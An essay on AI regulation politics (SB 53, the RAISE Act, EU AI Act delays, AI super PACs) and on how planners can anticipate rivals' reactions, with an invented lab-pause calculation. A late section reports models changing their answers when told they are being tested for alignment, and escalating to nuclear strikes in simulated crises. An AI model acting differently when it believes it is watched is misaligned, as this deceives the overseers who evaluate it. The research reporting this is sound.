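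SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts doubt on his stated reason for the veto because size still determines who is covered. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits and its duty of care, which could have exposed developers to large claims after a disaster. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a few weeks before it passed. Developers had fought such provisions, so their absence suggests that developers influenced the outcome, although an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had also recommended starting with transparency.

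OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice and federal testing. SB 53 partly met this request. It lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but signing the EU code does not exempt a company from the law. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

### New York copies the milder law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for six months while developers and investors lobbied against it, and she proposed replacing much of it with wording from SB 53.

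She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and added an office to oversee developers.

Developers wanted lower fines, and the maximum fell by 90%. But Trump's order against state laws, issued about a week before Hochul signed, gave her another reason to stay close to SB 53, which California had already passed. SB 53 gave developers a milder text to point to in New York, and it let Hochul sign a safety law and say she was building a common standard.

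### Delay in Europe

The EU's AI Act became stricter and then looser during negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added some, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral, which a former French digital minister advised, had lobbied for lighter rules. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models above a compute threshold.

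Companies then influenced the code of practice that explains those duties. Independent experts drafted it and met separately with developers. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. Campaigners blamed the companies' access, but the drafters may have concluded that discrimination fitted poorly in a chapter about catastrophes. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

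In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled this out the next day, but in November the Commission proposed a delay in its digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so the companies got 16 of the 24 months they had requested.

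Lobbying was only one cause of the delay. The bodies writing the technical standards were far behind, which left companies without standards to follow, so some postponement was likely even without the letter. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, so the delay mostly benefited companies that use AI rather than the developers of the most capable models.

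### What the campaign money bought

The two largest networks of AI super PACs take opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light rules and one national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Because both networks have industry backing, it is misleading to apply the label "industry money" to only one of them.

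*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favouring more regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

| Group | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
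|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its leading Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Less political power for AI companies | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Regulation of AI and data centres | All six candidates it opposed lost |

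Together, the last two groups' perfect records cover ten different people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Public First supported similar policies in both parties, but its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. In one Florida district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

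Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, reported backing winners in about 92% of its races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. A donation to a sure winner may still buy access and goodwill, but it doesn't show that the group can end a politician's career.

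That reputation gives such groups their influence. A legislator who expects a $10 million attack may never introduce a bill, and no record of spending or votes would show it. The midterms probably weakened this threat, though nobody can measure by how much.

### When the money mobilises opponents

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target in November 2025, when he was running for Congress in a crowded New York primary. He was well behind the leaders, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack helped his campaign. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted a friendlier vote in Congress, its spending achieved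 very little.

Other candidates used the industry's support against their opponents. Annie Andrews called Darline Graham, her Republican rival for the Senate in South Carolina, "Data Center Darline" and won, although Leading the Future had spent $3.2 million to $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the count. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the Republican Doug Fiefia attacked AI money and won his state Senate race in Utah in June. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

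The super PACs became more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have been copying Fairshake's habit of backing likely winners. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

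Much of the public anger would have existed without the super PACs. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and people have reasons to dislike a nearby data centre that are unrelated to campaign finance. The super PACs' spending gave candidates a name and a dollar figure to attach to that anger. It may have hurt the industry most in Fiefia's and Bores's races, where the targeted candidates could present the attacks as proof of their independence.

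### Sincere concern or regulatory capture?

Anthropic's 2024 letter said catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled federally, but that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The company therefore supported state laws. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of SB 1047, but Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice this meant no binding rules for the time being.

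The companies also differed over liability. Anthropic liked SB 1047's provision that courts should consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer was responsible for a disaster, while OpenAI opposed the bill. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to voluntary testing of its models by a federal centre. Anthropic now wants mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants the government to be able to block models that fail.

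That is a change for Anthropic, which in 2024 objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei says that the dangers were then too vague to write good rules about, and that models able to find software vulnerabilities have since made them concrete.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already uses. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company can stay independent. They will depend on the company if it pays them well, and they will apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them do. This is a strong objection to evaluators that companies accept voluntarily, but a weaker one to a law Amodei also proposes, under which the government would do the testing or license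 and inspect the testers.

The usual economic argument for capture is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue and a start-up with $200 million pays 10%. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, which excludes the start-up, so this kind of capture is less likely under SB 53. It would become a real danger if a federal law dropped the threshold.

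A company's support for a rule it already meets fits both readings. A better test is whether it supports rules that would hold it back more than its rivals. In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. The effect of such a limit depends on how it is written. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf says, a ceiling on capability would stop it first and let its rivals catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve its lead.

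### What a legislator could have anticipated

Wiener could have foreseen much of the opposition to SB 1047. The perjury clause added little, since California already punished people who knowingly file false documents, but it gave opponents the claim about jail. He removed the clause only in August, after opponents had made that claim for months. In its letter, Anthropic criticised the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to such side effects until very late.

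The campaign money was predictable too. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, nine months before AI investors launched a super PAC on the same model. (Brown won a seat back in 2026, despite $64 million of crypto money.) The push for preemption was also predictable, because one federal law becomes more valuable to a developer with each state that passes its own. States can weaken the case for preemption by imposing similar duties, as New York did, but then the mildest law sets the standard.

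Hashim expects Congress to pass a mandatory testing bill early in 2027, with narrower preemption of state laws than the industry wanted. If it does and Trump signs the bill, developers who fought state transparency laws will face much stricter rules.

Starting with a strict bill can be better than starting with a mild one, even if the mild one is more likely to pass. Suppose a strict bill would reduce a risk by 10 points and has a 30% chance of becoming law, so it is worth 3 points on average. A mild bill would reduce the risk by 4 points and has a 90% chance, so it is worth 3.6. But if the strict bill fails, the legislator still has a 70% chance of passing the mild one the next year. Starting with the strict bill is then worth 3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 4, or about 5 points, less any harm that occurs during the year of delay. California followed roughly this path, and Wiener, who wrote both bills,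 won a seat in Congress in November.

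## Why do planners leave out others' reactions?

Wiener was not unusual in drafting a measure without planning for the response. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports interviews with 101 managers about what they had considered before a recent price change or product launch. The researchers put similar questions to 47 executives playing a business simulation in which rivals' decisions strongly affect every firm's results. Across both studies, 89% mentioned internal matters such as costs and capacity, 82% mentioned customers, and 56% mentioned what competitors had done or were doing. Only 6% mentioned how competitors might react to the decision itself.

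Some managers may have thought about competitors' reactions without mentioning them. But when the interviewers asked about making a similar price change today, 18% brought up those reactions, compared with 5% when discussing the change they had actually made. Several regretted not having considered them.

The reasons lie partly in how people think, partly in how organisations work, and, for published plans, partly in the need to persuade readers.

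### How far ahead people think

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked each person in groups of 15 to 18 to choose a number from 0 to 100. In some groups, the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average won about $13. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so he picks 33. If he expects the others to reason that way too, he picks 22. If everyone repeated this reasoning indefinitely, they would all choose 0.

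Nobody in these groups chose 0 in the first round. Almost half the choices were close to the numbers for one or two steps of reasoning, and at most a tenth went further. The average was about 37, which made 25 the best choice, so a player who worked out the full solution and chose 0 would have lost to one who stopped after two steps. Choices fell towards 0 over the four rounds, but Nagel found no sign that most players were reasoning more deeply, and they seemed to be adjusting to the previous result.

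These players had nothing to think about except each other. The experiment helps explain why a planner who foresees a rival's reply may miss what comes after it, but not why so many managers never mentioned the first reply.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's 1999 market-entry experiment is closer to the managers' situation. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes the design. Each player had $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The entrants as a group therefore broke even if they exceeded the capacity by five. Ranks were random in 12 rounds and based on puzzle or trivia quiz scores in another 12.

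More players entered when their rank depended on skill, and entry was highest among people who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these forecasts that the main cause was overconfidence, not underestimating the number of entrants. These volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also signed up because they thought they were good.

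The result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. When Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, they found only very weak evidence of extra entry in the skill rounds, and the volunteers entered less often rather than more. A second experiment, in which players did sums, showed no effect. A 2007 study by Don Moore and colleagues, described in Collins's *Overconfidence*, may explain some of the difference. In that study, too many people entered industries that looked easy, and too few entered those that looked hard. In both cases they gave too much weight to their own prospects and too little to those of their competitors, who faced the same task. So neglecting competitors can make a planner too timid as well as too bold.

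### Assuming that others see what you see

Planners who do think about an opponent may assume he shares their values and beliefs, a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. In the 1960s, American officials expected North Vietnam to back down under the threat of a long and destructive war, partly because it now had factories to lose. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, argues that they worked hard to make the threat believable but overlooked the possibility that the North would believe it and still fight. Theodore Roosevelt made a similar mistake when he warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought American troops would help them, so both began attacking American property.

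Bystanders can surprise a planner in the same way. In 1907 and 1908, Roosevelt played up a dispute with Japan, hoping that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials decided instead that Washington needed a warning.

Jervis thought every policy paper should have a section on how the people affected will see each option. He found that governments rarely make this effort, because leaders assume their own intentions are obvious, especially when they don't want to expand.

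Leaders also misjudge their own influence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed that governments tend to take credit when another state does what they want, and to blame its internal politics or motives when it doesn't. For example, American representatives protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions. When it changed its position, they assumed they had persuaded it, because they knew about their own protests but little about the other pressures on it. A government that attributes a rival's hostility to the rival's character can also miss its own part in provoking that hostility.

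### What an organisation can control and measure

Montgomery and colleagues showed their results to 96 other experienced managers and asked for explanations. About 81% pointed to company culture, meaning the pressure for short-term returns, the appeal of things a manager can control, and the need to justify decisions to colleagues. A forecast of a rival's reaction is harder to defend to colleagues than a cost estimate based on the company's own accounts. Only 2% said that firms in these markets had little effect on each other.

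These are opinions about other people's behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than the interviews, but the simulation supports them. The same 47 executives answered questions about cutting a price, raising an advertising budget and choosing a market for a new product, and they mentioned competitors' reactions much more often for the price cut. Their reasoning ability was the same in all three cases, but a rival's price cut is quick and easy to see.

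Government offices have a similar problem. An export-control office can count the licences it refused and the companies it blacklisted. It has no comparable record of the chips a rival built because of those refusals, so its figures tend to measure the direct effect.

### What two AI strategies leave out

A published strategy also has to win support. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed experiments on persuasion in 1999 and found that raising an objection and answering it persuades people more than ignoring it, while raising it without answering it persuades them less than ignoring it. Strategy writers therefore have a reason to discuss only the rival reactions they can rebut.

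Two American documents show how this can look in practice. They are *2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The table lists one central step from each.

| | Anthropic | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Central step | Close loopholes in the chip controls and stop distillation | Control components of chipmaking machines, not just whole machines |
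| Expected effect | A lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 | China loses a way to equip its chip factories |
| Responses discussed | Home-made chips, more efficient training, smuggling, renting chips abroad | Diversion through other countries, allies that don't adopt similar controls |
| Responses left out | Retaliation, resistance from allies, an attempt to stop the United States before its lead is secure | Retaliation, home-made components |

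Anthropic discusses several responses at length. It answers the worry about home-made chips by pointing out that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls, yet its developers are still short of chips. It answers the worry that scarcity will make Chinese developers more inventive by arguing that finding better methods takes many experiments, and therefore compute, so a chip shortage would also slow the search for ways around it. Both answers are reasonable, and Huawei's production problems support the first.

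However, the two scenarios in Anthropic's paper differ mainly in what Washington does. In one it tightens the controls and America pulls ahead, and in the other it does not and China catches up. There is no scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and Beijing cuts off rare earths, although China had restricted them the year before. Anthropic also attributes China's shortage to the controls, but its drive for self-sufficiency to its own earlier plans. Both claims may be right, but under Jervis's hypothesis, supporters of the controls would believe them even if they were wrong.

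Anthropic predicts that a large American lead would deter Chinese aggression and give Washington leverage to obtain Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, but it gives little evidence for either prediction. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Beijing might instead see a "closing window", and cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became lasting. This possibility is worth planning for, but Bauschard doesn't show that it is likely.

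In its AI Action Plan, the White House paid more attention to allies. WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025) quotes the White House's intention to "induce" them to adopt matching controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls* lists the tools, which include tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The plan also recommends using location checks on chips to catch diversion. The White House published it in July 2025, a few months after Chinese licensing rules had left car factories short of magnets, but its recommendations on export controls don't discuss Chinese retaliation.

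Officials may have discussed retaliation in private. Admitting publicly that a magnet shortage could make Washington back down would have shown Beijing how to apply pressure, so readers of the published plan can't tell whether officials overlooked the response or chose not to mention it. McNamara discussed faster Soviet deployments in his memorandum to President Johnson, so an unpublished plan can contain much more about a rival than a public one. The managers in the interviews didn't need public support, though, so the need to persuade can't explain their silence.

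### Assuming a reaction without evidence

*Superintelligence Strategy* is open to the opposite criticism, that it relies too heavily on a rival's reaction. Its proposal depends on rivals sabotaging each other's AI projects, but governments do not always attack a project they fear. The United States, for example, held back from attacking China's nuclear programme.

Clark and Montgomery (1996), in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, measured how often people miss real reactions and how often they see reactions that never happened. Thirty-five teams of students and executives ran competing firms in a simulation. The teams regularly reported whether they were reacting to each competitor, and whether they thought that competitor had reacted to them.

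| | Team perceived a reaction | Team perceived none |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor reported reacting | 26 | 97 |
| Competitor did not report reacting | 49 | 338 |

The teams missed 79% of the reactions that competitors reported, and no one had reported 65% of the reactions the teams perceived. They got 26 of their 75 guesses right, only modestly better than the 18 or so they would have gotten right by assigning the guesses at random.

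Missing a reaction hurt a team's results. Late in the game, teams that perceived more reactions did better, whether or not those reactions were real. But a false alarm is probably less dangerous in a classroom game than in a dispute between armed states, where it can start a spiral of escalation. Clark and Montgomery also warn that a firm acting on a false alarm could provoke a harmless competitor.

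People arguing about policy often use a stock phrase to assume that a rival will or won't react. "They will do it anyway" means that the rival's behaviour doesn't depend on ours, while "It will only provoke them" means that it does. People can use either phrase against almost any measure without knowing anything about the rival, but they contradict themselves if they use both about the same behaviour in response to the same decision.

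In the invented chip control example from the start, the offset depends heavily on which claim is true. It was 50% on the assumption that the rival would have made 20 of its 55 home-made units anyway. If the rival would have made all 55 anyway, only the smuggling counts as a response, and the offset falls to 15%. If the control provoked all 55, the offset is 70%. A critic who says the control provoked only some of the units has to estimate how many.

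The same contradiction appears in arguments about a unilateral slowdown. An opponent may say both that China will race whatever the United States does and that an American pause would encourage China to race harder. Anyone who claims China's speed is fixed also has to accept that faster American development would neither provoke nor discourage China.

Evidence that fits both claims can't show which is true. In April 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this, but the ships were going to invade Norway. A new Chinese chip factory is similarly ambiguous evidence until someone finds out when and why its owners decided to build it.

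Sometimes the two claims are true of different people. Jervis observed that governments tend to see other states as more united than they are, and calling a state "they" encourages this mistake. China's government, for instance, wanted Chinese-made chip equipment long before many of the country's factories did. Even when a rival's leaders want to respond, they may be slow to do so because habits, organisations and budgets limit how far opponents can change, as Echevarria argued.

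## How can reactions be built into a plan and tested?

Planners are less likely to overlook a reaction if they work through every actor's response in eight steps:

1. List the actors who could change the result, including bystanders such as suppliers, customers and allies.
2. For each actor, write down its aims, its options, its constraints and what it can observe.
3. Estimate each actor's baseline.
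4. Choose its likeliest response and its most damaging one.
5. Recompute the net effect for both.
6. Add the planner's own next move and check whether the plan still works.
7. Name signposts, which are observable events that show whether an expected reaction is happening.
8. Set a date or an event at which to change course.

In the fourth step, the planner considers two responses because a planner who considers only the most likely one will miss a rare one that would ruin the plan, while almost no plan would succeed if everyone responded in the most damaging way.

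### A three-month pause, worked through

In an invented example, an AI lab that is four months ahead of its closest rival wants to pause training for three months while its researchers fix weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Both labs have been moving at the same speed, so in the baseline, without the pause, the lead stays at four months. The lab wants to keep a lead of at least one month because it thinks its rival is less careful. If nobody responds, the pause cuts the lead to one month, which is the lab's minimum.

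| Actor | Response | Probability | Change in the lab's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rival | Pauses for three months too | 30% | +3 |
| | Carries on | 50% | 0 |
| | Speeds up | 20% | −1 |
| Government | Orders a safety review that delays the rival | 20% | +1 |
| | Does nothing | 70% | 0 |
| | Gives the rival extra compute | 10% | −1 |
| Business customers | Stay | 80% | 0 |
| | Move to the rival, which buys more compute | 20% | −1 |
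| Cloud provider | Keeps the lab's idle chips free | 60% | 0 |
| | Rents them to the rival | 40% | −0.5 |

Multiplying each change by its probability gives an average of +0.7 months for the rival, +0.1 for the government, −0.2 for the customers and −0.2 for the cloud provider. Together the responses offset 0.4 of the three months, or 13%. The lab ends up 4 − 3 + 0.4 = 1.4 months ahead on average, so the plan seems to meet its goal.

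Outcomes vary widely around the average. If all four actors choose their most damaging response, the rival finishes 2.5 months ahead. If they decide independently, the lab has a 58% chance of keeping at least a month of lead and a 15% chance of falling behind.

The plan depends most on the estimated chance that the rival also pauses. If that chance is 10% instead of 30%, and the rival carries on in the remaining cases, the average lead falls to 0.8 months and the plan fails. The plan breaks even at about 17%. The other estimates would have to be much further off to make it fail. The chance that customers leave would have to triple to 60%, and even if a cloud provider were certain to rent out the chips, the lab would still have a lead of 1.1 months. The lab should therefore focus most of its research on the rival.

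The lead may also be shorter than four months. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, has two rivals trailing the leading company by only one month. With the responses in the table, a lab with a one-month lead would end up 1.6 months behind on average.

### Forecasting what the rival will do

A planner can estimate the rival's response by drawing a game tree. Each choice is a branch, each branch ends in a payoff, and the planner works backwards from the payoffs. If the lab will pause whatever happens, the rival can pause too and stay four months behind, or carry on and end up one month behind. A rival that cares only about its position will carry on, but one that also fears a disaster might pause.

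In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to model a race between countries and finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation. The result depends on the payoffs, which the planner has to guess.

People can also act out the dispute. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with game theory and unaided judgement on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between American football players and team owners. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. The unaided forecasters, many of them students, read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same, using their expertise. The role-players, also mostly students, each took one role and acted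 out the dispute in groups, often for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of the six conflicts and added three, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over water from the Euphrates.

| Correct forecasts | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
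|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six conflicts (2002) | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| Eight conflicts (2005) | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists' advantage over students in 2002 came mainly from the conflict that Green later dropped, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products and nobody represented the consumers. The game theorists were right 84% of the time in that conflict, against 76% for the role-plays. They did much worse when two sides had to deal with each other. Experience did not help them, as those with at least five years in the field were right 29% of the time and those with less were right 38% of the time.

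These results surprised 77 academics, students and practitioners, who had expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time. Managers may also reject a role-play when they dislike the result. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once played the managers of competing firms. They behaved so differently from what they believed about the market that they ignored the exercise. One executive later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

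But role-play has limits. Green's conflicts involved a few parties and one approaching decision, while a contest over chips lasts for years. Participants could choose only decisions on the list. In one conflict, over government support for artists, only 29% of the role-plays reached the real outcome, although the other methods did far worse. Green also tested whether the chosen decision was right, not how likely each decision was, so a lab whose role-plays end in a joint pause three times out of ten cannot conclude that a pause has a 30% probability.

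Still, role-playing is cheap. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it for writing an accurate description of the conflict. Combining each conflict's role-plays gave the right answer for seven of the eight conflicts.

### Red teams and wargames

A red team plays the adversary and tries to defeat the plan. It can find weaknesses the planners missed, but this is useful only if they accept what it finds. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank much of the American fleet with a surprise missile attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, so the rest of the exercise no longer tested the plan against an opponent who could act freely.

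Wargames usually last several turns, so players have to respond to each other's responses. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI, teams play governments such as the United States and China or companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. Facilitators who had run 43 games reported that races between teams were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But the designers decide how dangerous the technology is in the game, so these results partly reflect their assumptions.

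RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one of them. The players advise the US president after learning that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work) within 12 months. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

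These games can't be scored the way Green scored role-plays, because the events haven't happened yet. They are more useful for finding out which beliefs lead people to react differently. The lab in the example should try to learn whether its rival thinks coming first is decisive, because a rival that thinks so is less likely to join a pause.

### Language models as stand-in rivals

A language model can play a rival hundreds of times at little cost. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives played NATO. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the NATO players and outside experts recognised Russian methods in the model's mix of dubious legal claims, deniable undersea operations and staged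 media footage.

The experts also found the model too rational. For instance, it never made a nuclear threat, though its instructions did penalise escalation. Some participants thought it kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. That is a serious fault in a tool for predicting reactions, because planners want to know how a rival would respond to different plans.

Models behaved very differently in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set three of them against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Eight of the 30 available options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. If a lab asked these models whether its rival would join a pause, they might answer "no" because of their own tendencies, regardless of what the rival is like.

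Each model also forecast its opponent's next move. The forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In two of these games, the opponent mentioned GPT-5.2's record of restraint or bluffing just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A model that learns a rival's habits can therefore be most confident in its forecasts when the rival has a reason to change those habits.

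In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of American students had received in four simulations. The models mostly justified their decisions by citing stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about adversaries. They chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, after the situation had changed. Planners most need help at that later stage, when people tend to stop thinking ahead.

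Small changes to the instructions can also change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which running the same prompt again changed a model's decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

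Wolfe's experts judged whether the model seemed plausible, and Solopova and colleagues compared models with students. Neither study checked the models against governments' actual decisions. A fair version of Green's test would use disputes that ended after the models were trained, so that the outcomes could not be in the training data.

Until models pass such a test, they are better suited to suggesting responses for the planner's list than to estimating probabilities. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, and the NATO players argued over how to challenge it. A planner can use an idea like that without relying on the model's estimate of how likely it is.

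### Assumptions and signposts

Assumption-based planning is a way to test an existing plan. RAND developed it for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners first list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan, then identify those that a plausible event could break within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts to watch, shaping actions to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

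The Army had long assumed, for example, that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the troops to leave, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have called that the most likely of the three. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for possible events instead of making predictions.

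In one exercise, 16 experts were asked to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep, to keep them from simply extending current trends. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's role had become. Their questions, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, showed which changes would matter most.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for assumptions that a plan depends on. In the pause example, the load-bearing assumption is that the rival has at least a 17% chance of joining. Customer loyalty matters too, but the lab could be quite wrong about it without ruining the plan.

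Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can like a method that does not improve their plans. The argument for the method is that writing down an assumption takes little effort and lets other people check it.

A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. Suppose that a rival that intends to pause has an 80% chance of publicly praising the idea, and that one that doesn't has a 60% chance. Hearing the praise should raise the lab's estimate that the rival will pause only from 30% to 36%:

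(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

Cancelling a large order for compute is more expensive. If 80% of rivals that intend to pause would cancel such an order, but only 10% of those that don't, the same calculation gives a 77% chance that a rival that cancels intends to pause. The leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication gave the less expensive kind of sign.

The lab also has to decide beforehand what it will do with the information. It might decide to resume training after 30 days unless inspectors have confirmed that the rival has stopped. If it waits until then to decide, people who want the pause to succeed may treat every friendly remark as progress. Its hedging actions could include saving the training run so that engineers can restart it within a day.

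### Changing the reaction

A planner can also try to change how others respond. Announcing the 30-day limit would turn it into a **conditional commitment**, a promise to do something only if another actor does its part. A rival that carries on gains three months if the lab pauses that long regardless, but only one if the lab will resume after 30 days, so the rival has less reason to refuse to pause.

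Even if the rival is no more likely to join, the lab's average lead at the end rises from 1.4 months to 2.8. But the lab does less safety work, because the average pause shortens from 3 months to 1.6. The lab must also be willing to resume with its safeguards unfinished, or the rival will treat the limit as a bluff. Competitors that agree to slow down together may also need government permission under competition law. Amodei's offer to join a worldwide pause if China does is conditional in the same way.

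**Verification** makes such a promise workable by showing each side whether the other has stopped. Inspectors cost money, and they see secrets a competitor would want. They could also make the race more dangerous by revealing how close it is, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two companies can reduce these risks by letting inspectors report only whether training has stopped, though inspectors may then find it harder to explain why they suspect a violation.

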